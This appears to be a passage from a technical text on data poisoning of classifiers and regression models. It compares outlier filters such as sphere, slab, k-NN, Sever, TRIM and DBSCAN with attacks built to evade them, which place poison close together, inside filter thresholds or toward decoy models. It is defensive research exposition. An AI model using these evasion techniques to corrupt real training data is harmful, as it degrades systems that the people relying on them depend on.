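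## Poison placed close together or just inside the threshold

An attacker who can add only 3% poison cannot move a centroid far, but can still do a lot of damage without moving it. Koh and colleagues designed three attacks to get past five common filters at once, and the most effective one raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poison. The attacks place poisoned points close together because some filters accept any point that has near neighbours. Other filters draw a boundary that a few poisoned points barely shift, so the attacks also search the positions that the filters accept for those that do the most harm.

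### The five filters

The defender in this study has no trusted data. He computes each filter from the clean and poisoned points together and removes the 5% of points in each class with the highest outlier scores.

| Filter | Outlier score | What the defender computes from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Distance to the centroid of the labelled class | Class centroids |
| Slab | Distance to that centroid along the line through both centroids | Class centroids |
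| Loss | Loss on the point under a model trained on all the data | A trained model |
| Projection | Length of the part of the point that lies outside the data's main directions | The main directions |
| k-NN distance | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | Nothing; it uses the whole data set |

The loss filter resembles a single round of TRIM. The projection filter uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the data extend furthest. The filter keeps just enough directions to account for more than 95% of the points' total squared length, then scores each point by how much of it lies outside those directions.

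### Poisoned points as each other's neighbours

In the nearest-neighbour filter example, the trusted points were at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a new point at 9 scored 6 with k = 2. Adding more points at 9 would not change that score, because the filter measures distances only to trusted points.

Now suppose the same five genuine points are part of an untrusted data set, and the defender measures distances within that set. A single poisoned point at 9 still scores 6. If the attacker adds a second point at 9, both score 5, because each has the other as its nearest neighbour and the genuine point at 4 as its second-nearest. With three poisoned points at 9, each has two neighbours at distance 0 and scores 0, while the genuine points still score 1 or 2. A filter that removes the highest-scoring points would discard the genuine points at 0 and 4 before any poisoned ones.

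Placing k + 1 copies of a poisoned point in one place gives every copy a k-NN distance of 0. With k = 5 that takes six points, and an attacker who controls 3% of the Enron training set has 124. The defender could raise k to at least the number of poisoned points. With k = 3, the three points at 9 would score 5 and stand out again. But the defender rarely knows how many points are poisoned, and with a large k, every small group of genuine points looks like outliers too.

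Nearest-neighbour filters have difficulty detecting poison placed close together, as do clustering methods such as DBSCAN, which treat dense groups as normal. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite this weakness of nearest-neighbour filters to argue for a detector built on auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it. A point is suspicious if the network rebuilds it badly or if a classifier attached to the compressed version predicts a different label. This detector can also learn from the poison, so they stop training the classifier early, before it fits patterns that only a minority of the data share.

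Placing poison close together also helps it evade the loss and projection filters. Fitting a single odd point does little to reduce a model's total training loss, but fitting one of 100 points in the same place fits them all. Training is therefore more likely to fit them, which gives them a low loss. For the projection filter, 100 copies add all their length to one direction instead of spreading it over many, as scattered points would. That direction is then more likely to count as one of the data's main directions, which lowers the copies' scores.

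### The most damaging point that still passes

The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool in this way, because a group of poisoned points outside the boundary stays outside unless it moves the centroids. The attacker therefore looks for the most harmful poison inside the boundary. This is the nested problem from the first section, except that all the poison must lie in the feasible set F and the attacker measures the damage on the test data.

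Koh and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the filter removes no clean points and by computing the feasible set F from the clean data alone. With so little poison, the centroids barely move, so the real feasible set is nearly the same. They note that the first assumption favours the defender, because a cleverer attacker might also cause the filter to remove useful clean points.

The search would still be slow if the attacker had to choose a separate position for each of several hundred points. Koh and colleagues prove that two positions are enough if the defender trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model, the filter is fixed, and the feasible set for each class is convex. A set is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Under these conditions, if some set of feasible poisoned points leads to a particular model, the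 attacker can produce the same model with no more points, using just one position in each class.

The reason is easiest to see for the hinge loss. Training ends when the pulls of all the points on the model's weights balance the penalty on large weights. A point x with label y pulls the weights by yx if the model misclassifies it or classifies it correctly by too small a margin, and otherwise does not pull. The poison therefore affects the model only through the sum of its pulls.

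The earlier example has centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), a sphere of radius 5 and a slab that allows 3 units along the line between the centroids. An attacker adds three points with the first label at (−1, −4), (−1, 0) and (−1, 4). All three pass both filters, and the model θ = (1, 0.2) misclassifies all of them. Their combined pull is (−3, 0).

Three copies of their average, (−1, 0), have the same combined pull. The average lies in the feasible set because the set is convex, and the model misclassifies it too. The attacker can do the same with the poison in the other class and drop any points that have no pull. This leaves poison in at most two positions and produces the same model as before. Because the copies are 0 units apart instead of the original 4, the poison now also passes the k-NN filter.

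For logistic regression, the attacker has to use a weighted average, because points that the model gets badly wrong pull harder than others and must count for more. With this loss, each copy of the weighted average pulls at least as hard as the original points did on average, so he never needs more copies than he had points. The exact number may be a fraction, which he has to round.

The proof covers only a fixed filter. When the filter depends on the data, moving the poison to two positions also changes the feasible set. Koh and colleagues argue that this change will usually favour the attacker, for the reasons given above, but they do not prove it. Steinhardt and colleagues' result of up to four positions applies to poison that also moves the filter. The number of positions rises quickly with more than two classes, and an attack on a ten-class support vector machine may need 90.

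### Three ways to search

The influence attack is the most direct of the three. Like the optimised attack of Paudice and colleagues, it moves the poison step by step in the direction that increases the loss. After each step, it returns any point that has left the feasible set to the nearest position inside. It needs to adjust only two positions, but each step takes a lot of computation when the data has many coordinates, and the search can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

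In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model for the defender to end up with, called the decoy, and then looks for poison that leads to it. The decoy has to make many errors on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. If it fit the clean data badly, the defender's training would find a better model even with 3% poison.

To find a decoy, the attacker trains on the clean data plus some test points with flipped labels. He chooses test points on which the clean model already has a high loss, since that model will often fit their flipped versions quite well. The decoy's average loss on the clean data can exceed the clean model's by at most

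(number of flipped points ÷ number of clean points) × the clean model's average loss on the flipped points,

leaving aside the penalty on large weights. If there are a tenth as many flipped points as clean ones, and the clean model's average loss on them is 0.3, the increase is at most 0.03.

Once the attacker has fixed the decoy, he can calculate how hard the clean data pull the weights away from it. The poison has to pull equally hard in the opposite direction. Finding poison points in the feasible set that do this is a convex problem for a support vector machine and a given split of the poison between the two classes, so standard software solves it quickly. The attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe this balance at the end of training. In practice, aiming for a very bad decoy and falling short sometimes did more damage than reaching a milder one.

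The min-max attack extends the algorithm that Steinhardt and colleagues used for their certificate, which repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss. When there is little poison, this can fail because the defender's best option may be to fit the clean data and ignore the poison. The poison then does little harm, and the loss filter can detect it by its high loss. Koh and colleagues therefore accept only points that have a low loss under a decoy model. Training on these points moves the model towards the decoy, and the closer it gets, the less likely the loss filter is to flag them. A defender therefore cannot rely on poison having a high loss after training.

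Poisoning text data needs further work, because random rounding to whole word counts moves copies of the same point to different places and farther from the centroid. Suppose the ideal point has 1,000 coordinates at 0.5 and the centroid is at zero in each. The squared distance is 250. After rounding, about half the coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0, so the squared distance is about 500. The distance grows from 15.8 to about 22.4, which may put the point outside the sphere.

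Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for the effect of rounding by searching in a smaller sphere, which also ruled out some useful positions. The later attacks instead keep the expected squared distance after rounding below the limit. The min-max attack also includes two or three identical copies of each rounded point to keep the poison close together.

### Results on text and images

The main experiments used linear support vector machines. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against the same poison and judged each attack by its result against the most effective filter. The table gives the test error on Enron with 3% poison. Without poison, the error was 2.9%. In the last column, the attacker knows the clean training data but not the test data.

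| Attack | Error if the attacker knows the test data | Error if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack took 286 minutes with a graphics processor to raise the error to 17%, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds without one. On the IMDB film review dataset, which was too large for the influence attack, 750 poisoned reviews raised the error from 12% to 29%.

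Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them. The new attacks had almost no effect on the classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s, which are well separated. With all ten digits, however, they raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% with the sphere filter and to 13.7% with the loss filter. A filter's success on one pair of digits is therefore weak evidence that it protects the full task.

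The five filters did not contribute equally. On Enron, the slab filter lowered the error by only a few percentage points, and Koh and colleagues note that poison in two positions passes the k-NN filter automatically. The projection filter was more useful against scattered poison. When a version of the influence attack moved every poisoned point separately, the loss and projection filters removed many of the points, and the error under those filters stayed at or below 11%. The loss filter also limited the min-max attack to 10.0% error when the attacker used no decoy.

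All of these attackers knew the clean training data and how the defender would train. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or training algorithm without telling the attacker, the attacks generally still worked, but the loss filter caused problems for all three attacks. The poison had a low loss under the model the attacker expected, but the defender had trained a different one. An attacker can allow for this by leaving a wider margin below the threshold, but this means giving up some of the more harmful positions.

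Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights can make the classifier easier to poison, even though it limits how far any single point can move the model. With the hinge loss, a poisoned point stops influencing training once the model fits it by a sufficient margin, and a model restricted to small weights may never reach that margin. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced the harm when the defender chose it using a small trusted set, so the effect seems to depend on the attack and on how the defender sets the penalty.

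### Removing duplicates

A defender could counter an attack that uses only two positions by deleting repeated points. Koh and colleagues answer that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The noisy copies are still close enough together to pass the k-NN filter and have almost the same effect on the model.

Noise of this kind is easy to add to images and other data with continuous values. In text, the smallest change is one word, but that is enough to make two messages different. Random rounding already produces many variants of the same ideal message. A check for duplicates would remove the deliberate copies in the min-max attack, so an attacker who expected such a check would have to change a word in each copy.

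Deleting duplicates also affects clean data. When Paudice and colleagues removed the duplicates from the unpoisoned Spambase dataset, they lost about 11% of the emails. Keeping one copy of each message does less damage than deleting every copy, but it still changes how much weight the classifier gives to common messages.

### Removing points that lie too close together

The poisoned points remain close to one another even with noise, so a defender can reverse the usual test and remove points whose neighbours are unusually near. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, tested such a filter against an attack that Cinà and colleagues published in 2021.

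Beta Poisoning avoids the nested problem. The attacker takes a weighted sum of several genuine examples of one class, say handwritten 4s, and adjusts the weights, called β, until the result lies where examples of that class are most common. He then labels it as the other class, say 6. With many such points in the training data, no straight line can separate the two classes. The poisoned points all end up near the average 4, and therefore near one another.

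The too-close filter calculates each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and removes the point if this average falls below a threshold. The number of neighbours is 10% of the size of the data set. Gulciftci and Gursoy compared it with three other filters that use the position of the poison:

- The mean-distance filter removes points that lie within a set distance of the other class's centroid.
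- The clustering filter sorts the same distances into groups and removes the group nearest to that centroid.
- The neighbourhood filter removes a point if the most common label among its nearest neighbours changes when the filter looks at twice as many of them.

They used a poison rate of 20% and averaged the results over five runs. The tasks were to tell 4s from 6s in MNIST and aeroplanes from ships in CIFAR-10. They also ran a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of removed points that were poison, and the second is the share of the poison that the filter removed.

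| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too-close | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.6% |
| Mean-distance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Clustering | 100% / 100% | 95.2% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 54.5% / 100% | 61.9% / 98.0% | 39.3% / 95.0% |

These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the settings that gave each filter its highest accuracy. This requires knowing which points are poison. For the too-close filter, thresholds between 3 and 5 worked on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lower thresholds missed poison and higher ones removed clean points. A defender with only the unlabelled mixture would need some other way to find that range.

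The large amount of poison also helped the attack get past the filter, which averages each point's distance to its neighbours. With 1,000 clean points and 200 poisoned ones, the filter uses 120 neighbours, and for a poisoned point all 120 can be poison. With 30 poisoned points, as in an attack with ε = 0.03, it uses 103 neighbours, of which at most 29 are poison and at least 74 are genuine, so the average depends mostly on the distance to genuine data.

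Beta Poisoning might still stand out in that case, because points near the middle of a class are fairly close to all its members. The min-max attack tends to put its poison near the edge of the feasible set, where genuine points are further away, so the poison's average distance could be normal or even high. Using fewer neighbours would help, but the right number again depends on how much poison there is.

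Older filters may also catch Beta Poisoning easily. Its points lie near the centroid of one class but have the label of the other, and the slab filter is designed to remove such points. In the example with centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), suppose the first class has 100 genuine points and the attacker adds 20 points at (−2, 0) labeled as that class. The first centroid moves only to about (1.3, 0), which is still 3.3 units from the poison, so a slab filter with a threshold of 3 units removes all 20. Gulciftci and Gursoy compared their four filters only with one another, so their results do not show how much the too-close filter adds to the slab filter.

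### Dense clean data and an attacker who knows the rule

Genuine points can also lie very close together. A shop may send thousands of receipts that differ only in the name and the amount, and a filter that removes points for being too close together could remove them all, leaving the classifier with no examples of a common, legitimate kind of mail. Gulciftci and Gursoy expect their filter to have more difficulty with densely packed data. A defender could instead keep a few examples from each dense group. That would preserve some receipts and reduce the weight of any poison placed close together, but some poison could remain.

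An attacker who knows about the filter can spread the poison out. In the line example, he could replace the three points at 9 with points at 8, 9 and 10. With k = 2, these score 2, 1 and 2, while the five genuine points score 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2. No threshold on this score, whether it removes high values or low ones, can separate the poison from the genuine data. The average position of the poison is still 9, so under the hinge loss the three points contribute the same total gradient as before, provided the model still misclassifies each one or classifies it correctly by too small a margin.

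Spreading out costs the attacker something if a sphere filter is also in place. Suppose the sphere has radius r and the too-close rule forces every pair of poisoned points to be at least t apart. The average squared distance from the poison to the class centroid is the squared distance s² from the poison's own centre to that centroid, plus the average squared distance of the points from their own centre. With many points, the second part is at least about t²/2. All the points have to fit in the sphere, so

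s² ≤ r² − t²/2, approximately.

With r = 5, the centre of the poison could be up to 5 units from the class centroid if the points could share one position. With t = 6, the limit falls to about 2.6 units, which would seriously restrict the attacker. With t = 1, it is 4.95 units, which is almost no restriction.

The defender can set t high only if the genuine points are all far apart. If there is one dense group, such as the receipts, he must either lower t to the spacing within that group or lose most of it. A filter based on a point's k nearest neighbours is also weaker than a rule that applies to every pair. If it uses the distance to the k-th neighbour, the attacker can still put k copies in each position. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their filters for future work, so their near-perfect scores apply to an attacker who uses unmodified Beta Poisoning.

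## Why many dimensions weaken distance tests, and filters based on variance

A sphere filter has to accept poison that lies as far from the centre as genuine points do. In data with thousands of coordinates, genuine points lie far from the centre, so a little poison at the same distance can move the centre a long way, although it would hardly do so in data with few coordinates.

### Where the genuine points are

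Suppose each point in a class has d coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a point from the centre is the sum of its d squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the sum is about d and the distance is about √d. The standard deviation of the distances is about 0.7, however many coordinates there are. With 10,000 coordinates, more than 99% of the genuine points lie between 98 and 102 units from the centre.

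A defender who wants to keep these points must set the threshold above 100. An attacker can then place all the poison 100 units out in the same direction. If the poison is a share ε of the dataset, the average moves by ε√d. With 3% poison the shift is 3, or three standard deviations of a coordinate, although no poisoned point is unusually far away. The limit of r × m/n on how far poison can move a centroid still holds, but the radius r is now 100.

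| Coordinates (d) | Distance of a typical point (√d) | Shift caused by 3% poison | Variance along the poison's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 292 |

Measuring from the shifted average works slightly worse, because the poison is only 97 units from it while the genuine points are still about 100 units away. A nearest-neighbour filter with trusted data does no better, because two genuine points are typically √(2d), or about 141 units, apart, and a poisoned point is just as far from a genuine one. Checking the coordinates one at a time also fails if the attacker chooses the point with the value 1 in every coordinate, which is 100 units from the centre but only one standard deviation from the average in each coordinate.

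*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of poison that simple outlier removal can tolerate on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates that is about 1%, the share at which the shift in the example reaches one standard deviation. The IMDB film reviews, which were easy to poison even when the filter used the true centroids, have almost nine times as many coordinates.

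### The direction of greatest variance

A genuine point is far from the centre because it deviates a little in each of 10,000 directions. The poisoned points all deviate in one direction, and this raises the variance along it to

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε(1 − ε) × d = 0.97 + 291 ≈ 292.

The first term is the spread of the genuine points, and the second comes from the gap between them and the poison. Without poison, the variance would be 1. If the poison has the value 1 in every coordinate, the variance of each coordinate stays close to 1, so the defender has to search all directions and not only the axes, which singular value decomposition does efficiently.

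The projection filter that Koh's group tested treats the directions with the most variation as normal, whereas a variance filter is suspicious of them:

1. Compute the average of all points and find the direction along which their variance is greatest.
2. Stop if this variance is no larger than genuine data could plausibly produce.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
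4. Remove the points with the highest scores and start again.

In the example, the poison lies 97 units from the average along this direction and scores 9,409. The genuine points lie about 3 units away on the other side and score 10 on average, so the two groups are easy to separate.

The theoretical version of the filter draws its threshold at random between zero and the highest score, so each point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. If the poisoned points account for more than half of the total score, the filter removes more poison than genuine data on average. Here they account for 97% of it, and one round removes all of the poison and, on average, about 0.1% of the genuine points.

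An attacker who knows the rule will move his poison closer, but this limits the harm. Suppose the filter stops once the variance in every direction is at most V. If a share ε of the remaining points is poison and its centre is D units from the genuine centre, the gap alone contributes ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance. This cannot exceed V, so the shift of the average, εD, is at most

√(εV / (1 − ε)).

With V = 2 and ε = 0.03, the limit is 0.25, compared with the 3 units the attacker achieved against the sphere. The formula does not contain d, so adding coordinates does not help the attacker. Genuine points that the filter removes by mistake can also shift the average, but if there are few of them, this shift is of the same order.

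The guarantee holds only if the variance of the genuine data is limited in every direction and the defender knows roughly what the limit is. If genuine points have a variance of 100 along one direction, V must be at least 100 and the bound rises to about 1.8. The defender also needs plenty of data, because with only as many genuine points as coordinates, chance alone raises the greatest variance in a sample from 1 to about 4.

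A rare but legitimate group can also produce a direction of high variance. If 3% of the points were legitimate messages 100 units out in one direction, the filter would remove them just as it removes poison.

### Sever: variance among gradients

A filter that protects the average of the inputs does not necessarily protect a classifier. For example, an attacker can flip a label without changing the input. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore apply the variance filter to gradients, which measure how each point would change the model's parameters. For linear regression with squared error, the gradient for input x, label y and parameters w is x(w·x − y), so a wrong label changes the gradient even when the input is genuine.

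Sever works with any ordinary training method:

1. Train the model on all the remaining data.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its gradient along that direction.
5. Remove the points with the highest scores and train again.

Poison can have a large effect on the model only if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction, which is the pattern step 3 tests for. When training ends, all the gradients add up to roughly zero, so the poison gradients must cancel whatever the clean gradients add up to. By the same calculation as for the average, if the variance of the gradients stays below V, the average clean gradient has magnitude at most √(εV / (1 − ε)).

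Sever's theorem assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, for all possible model parameters, and that there are enough clean points for their average gradient to be close to the true one. The attacker may replace a fraction ε of the data, which gives them more power than only adding points. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 9/10, Sever returns a model at which the gradient of the true loss has a size at most on the order of σ√ε, plus any error left by the training method.

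If the loss is convex and the parameters are limited in size, a small gradient means the loss is close to its minimum. For a neural network, it means only that training has stopped where the loss is nearly flat, which may be far above the minimum.

The theory gives little idea of the loss to expect in practice or the number of examples needed. For the hinge and logistic losses, one version of the result bounds the excess loss by a multiple of ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1% poison, ε^(1/4) is already 0.32, before multiplying by the unknown constant. One result for linear regression needs on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With 500 coordinates and 3% poison, this is more than 10¹⁶, whereas the researchers' own experiment with 500 coordinates used 5,000. The experiments therefore test a method that the theorems suggest, but under conditions that the theorems do not cover.

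### Sever on spam, and against a later attack

The main test on real data used the Enron emails. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated the poison with the attack algorithm from Koh's group, in 96 settings. They compared Sever with filters that remove points by distance from the mean, by loss or by the length of the gradient. One filter measured each gradient's distance from the average gradient, so it differed from Sever only in ignoring direction.

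With 1% poison, the worst attack on Sever raised the classifier's error from 3% to 7.3%, while the worst attacks on the alternatives raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%.

With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. The error never exceeded 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks that the researchers examined. The other six succeeded because Sever missed some of the poison at first. The model classified those points correctly by a sufficient margin, so their gradients were zero. After Sever removed the rest of the poison, the retrained model misclassified the missed points, and their scores became large. Sever had run only two rounds of removal, and a third reduced the error on all six attacks to at most 7.4%. But the researchers chose the third round after seeing the failure, and a defender would not know how many rounds to run.

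In these experiments, the true ε determined what share of the points Sever removed, instead of Sever removing points until the variance fell below a limit. The defender therefore needs an estimate of ε, as with TRIM.

In a second experiment, the researchers attacked a linear regression model that predicted how strongly chemical compounds act on a protein. They placed all the poison around one point, chosen to cancel the relation between inputs and outputs in the clean data, and the model learned to predict zero for every input. The poison's distances and losses were well within the range of the genuine data. Most of the simpler alternatives to Sever did worse than no filter at all, because they removed mainly genuine points and so gave the poison more weight. At 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42 and the alternatives had between 1.51 and 2.33, compared with an error of 1.23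 on clean data.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) refined the KKT attack into a stronger one called Gradient Canceling. The poison still cancels the gradient of the clean data, but the attacker now gets the decoy by altering a trained model's parameters directly, and the method works for any loss.

They tested the attack on all ten MNIST digits, with Sever removing exactly as many data points as the attacker had added. At 3% poison, the accuracy of a logistic regression model fell by 22.8 percentage points without a filter and by 12.8 with Sever. The accuracy of a small convolutional network fell by 9.6 percentage points without a filter and by 5.6 with Sever.

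This version of the attack could use pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison within the range of the clean images, logistic regression lost 11.3 points without a filter and 9.7 with Sever. Sever prevented nearly half of the damage from unrealistic images but only about a seventh when the pixel values were normal. A check for impossible pixel values would have forced the attacker to use the weaker version, which would have reduced the damage more than Sever did against the stronger version.

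Sever helped even less when more of the data was poisoned. At ε = 0.1, with no limit on pixel values, logistic regression lost 63.8 points without Sever and 59.8 with it.

Sever also gave uneven protection against attacks on small groups. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on face photographs and gave Sever the exact number of poisoned examples. It reduced the damage to the worst-hit group from 48 points to 17, but the damage to the fourth-worst group only from 24 points to 18. When the attacker used a quarter as much poison, Sever reduced the damage to one group from 16 points to zero, but the damage to another was 13 points with Sever and 12 without it. Poison aimed at a small group makes up only a small share of the data set, so it may add too little variance to stand out.

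### TRIM: keeping the points with the smallest loss

TRIM, which trains repeatedly on the points with the lowest loss, does not look for a direction at all. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and an attacker can choose both the inputs and the numbers attached to them. If there are n clean points and αn poisoned ones, the aim is to find the n points, and the model, that together give the lowest training loss:

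minimise L(θ; I) over all models θ and all sets I of n points.

There are far too many sets to try them all, so TRIM starts from a random one and alternates between fitting the model and choosing the points again. Neither step can increase the loss, and the number of sets is finite, so the procedure always stops, though it may stop at a set that is not the best one.

For the best set there is a guarantee, and for regression without a penalty on large weights the argument is short. Let L* be the average loss on the clean data of a model trained only on that data. The clean data are themselves one of the candidate sets, so the best set cannot have an average loss above L*. At most αn of its points are poison, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The squared errors on those clean points add up to at most nL*, so their average is at most

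L* / (1 − α).

With α = 0.2, the error on these points is at most 1.25 times L*, whatever the attacker does. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of the clean data, unlike the guarantee for Sever.

The bound does not cover the other clean points, which can be as numerous as the poisoned points. The paper argues that the error on a large clean subset should be close to the error on all the clean data, but this may not hold because TRIM leaves out the points that the model fits worst. The clean points left out could be a whole rare group, as in the earlier artificial example, where TRIM removed the genuine members of a poisoned group.

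The experiments predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices, using 1,400 records from each dataset and up to 20% poison. Without a defence, the strongest attack at 20% poison changed the median patient's predicted warfarin dose by 139% under one regression method. On house prices, it raised another method's mean squared error 60-fold. Two standard techniques from robust statistics failed on the house price task. Huber regression, which reduces the weight of large errors, more than tripled the error of the undefended model. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets, left the error at 4.7 times the clean level. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of the clean level in every case but one, where it was about 6% lower.

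Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true number of poisoned points in these tests. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) poisoned 4% of the same three data sets and gave TRIM estimates of the poisoning rate between 0 and 10%. Test error was lowest when the estimate was the correct 4% and rose when it was higher or lower.

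A variant called iTrim runs TRIM with increasing estimates of the share of poisoned data and tracks the training loss. While poison remains, each increase removes points with very large errors, and the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, the loss levels off, and iTrim uses the first estimate at which this happens. On 26 data sets, it did better than TRIM with a fixed estimate of 14%, which was deliberately set high. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, the median error across seven regression methods rose from 8.49 to 11.07 without a defence, but was 8.51 with iTrim.

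The attack in these tests moved each poisoned point's target value to the opposite end of its range, which produces very large errors and an obvious bend in the loss curve. Poison with moderate errors would make the bend harder to find. In classification, attackers can give their poison a lower loss than the clean data, as the attacks designed against the loss filter did.

### Why the best subset is hard to find

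TRIM's guarantee would be more useful if an efficient algorithm could always find the best set of points. There is probably no such algorithm for support vector machines, according to *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020). In their version of the problem, the defender knows that z of the n points are poisoned and must find the n − z points that can be separated with the widest margin. They prove that this is NP-complete even in the one-class case, where a plane has to separate the points from the origin. An algorithm that always solved it quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

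The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a data set. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition involves three variables. For every variable, the construction adds two points on opposite sides of the origin. No plane can separate both from the origin, so the defender has to discard one of each pair, and the choice of which one sets the variable to true or false. One extra pair fixes the orientation, and z is just large enough to discard one point from every pair. Each condition becomes another point, placed so that the margin can reach a certain width only if the choices satisfy that condition. Finding the widest margin therefore solves the puzzle.

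Approximating the best margin to within any chosen tolerance is also hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in both the size of the data and the inverse of the tolerance. The construction does not rule out a fast algorithm for a fixed tolerance, such as 10%.

These results concern worst-case data, and most real data sets do not encode hard logic problems. The results do not contradict the guarantee for Sever, which requires the clean gradients to have limited variance and covers finding a good model rather than the best subset. They explain why a defence that is both fast and provable has to assume something about the clean data.

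### DBSCAN and the shape of the clean data

Ding and colleagues make such an assumption in their analysis of DBSCAN, a clustering method that Laishram and Phoha had used against poisoning in 2016. DBSCAN needs a radius r and a threshold for the number of neighbours. A point with more neighbours within r than the threshold is a core point. A point with fewer that lies within r of a core point is a border point, and every other point is an outlier. Core and border points within r of each other belong to the same cluster. The defender runs DBSCAN on each class separately and keeps only the largest cluster, so poison does not pass the filter just because its points are close together.

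The theorem says that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data, with no poison in it and no genuine point missing, under these conditions:

- The clean points of a class come from one connected region with a smooth boundary, and there are enough of them to fill it densely.
- Every poisoned point lies more than a distance δ outside that region.
- The poisoned points are fewer than the clean ones.
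- The defender sets r to δ, or to a smaller value if the boundary curves sharply.

How many clean points are enough depends on the region's doubling dimension ρ, which measures how fast the region grows as one moves outwards. It is the smallest number for which 2^ρ balls of radius s can always cover the part of the region inside a ball of radius 2s. Points on a flat sheet have a low doubling dimension even if each point has thousands of coordinates. The required number of points does not depend on the number of coordinates, but it contains the factor (Δ/δ)^(2ρ), where Δ is the width of the region. If Δ is ten times δ, this factor is 10,000 for ρ = 2 and 10²⁰ for ρ = 10.

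Data with many coordinates may therefore be easy to defend if they vary in only a few ways. Ding and colleagues tested this by running the min-max attack from Koh's group on artificial classes lying on curved surfaces. They used the degree of the polynomial defining each surface as a rough stand-in for its intrinsic dimension. Raising the degree from 25 to 65 sharply reduced the accuracy of most defences and had a larger effect than changing the number of coordinates.

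On three real data sets with up to 112 coordinates and 4–10% poison, DBSCAN gave considerably better accuracy than the sphere, slab, loss and k-NN filters. The comparison favours DBSCAN, because the attack was designed to get past the other filters but not DBSCAN. The researchers also adjusted r until the largest cluster had the right number of points, which again requires knowing z.

The conditions exclude many realistic attacks. If an attacker flips the label of a point where two classes overlap, the poisoned point lies inside the clean region, and the theorem does not apply. An attacker who knows r can place points slightly less than r from genuine ones, so that they join the main cluster. A class made up of separate groups, such as 7s with and without a bar, violates the first condition even without an attack, and DBSCAN may keep only the larger group.

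### Voting without detection

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, gives a guarantee without trying to find the poison. A fixed rule assigns each training point to one of k parts, the defender trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every input. An added point enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label leads by more than 2m votes, m added points cannot change the result. Unlike Sever's guarantee, this one covers individual predictions and needs no assumption about the clean data. But each model trains on very little data. Lu and colleagues tested the method with k = 1,200 on MNIST, where 42,000 training images leave 35 for each model. Even without poison, the accuracy of a small neural network fell from 98.0% to 94.7%. This 3.3-point drop was larger than the 2.3-point drop that the Gradient Canceling attack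 caused in a single undefended network with 0.8% poison.

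## Comparing a point's label with its neighbours' labels

Flipping a label doesn't change the input, so a distance filter can miss the flip when the two classes lie close together. In the line example, the trusted points of class A were at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the k-NN filter kept a point at 5 that was mislabelled as A. Suppose this point comes from class B, whose other members are at 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. Its three nearest neighbours are at 5.5, 4 and 6, and two of them belong to B, so a filter that compares labels would flag the point.

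### Correcting labels by majority vote

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, built a defence on this comparison after their distance filters had done poorly against flipped labels. It corrects suspicious labels instead of deleting the points:

1. For each training point, find its k nearest neighbours among the other training points.
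2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that have it.
3. If this share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the point that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
4. If necessary, repeat the procedure until no more labels change.

With two classes, the most common label among a point's neighbours always has at least half the votes. At η = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, every point therefore receives its neighbours' most common label, whatever its own label was.

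The attack in these experiments chose which labels to flip one at a time. At each step, it tried flipping each remaining label, retrained the classifier after each trial flip, and kept the flip that caused the highest loss on separate data. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 in this way takes 1,810 training runs.

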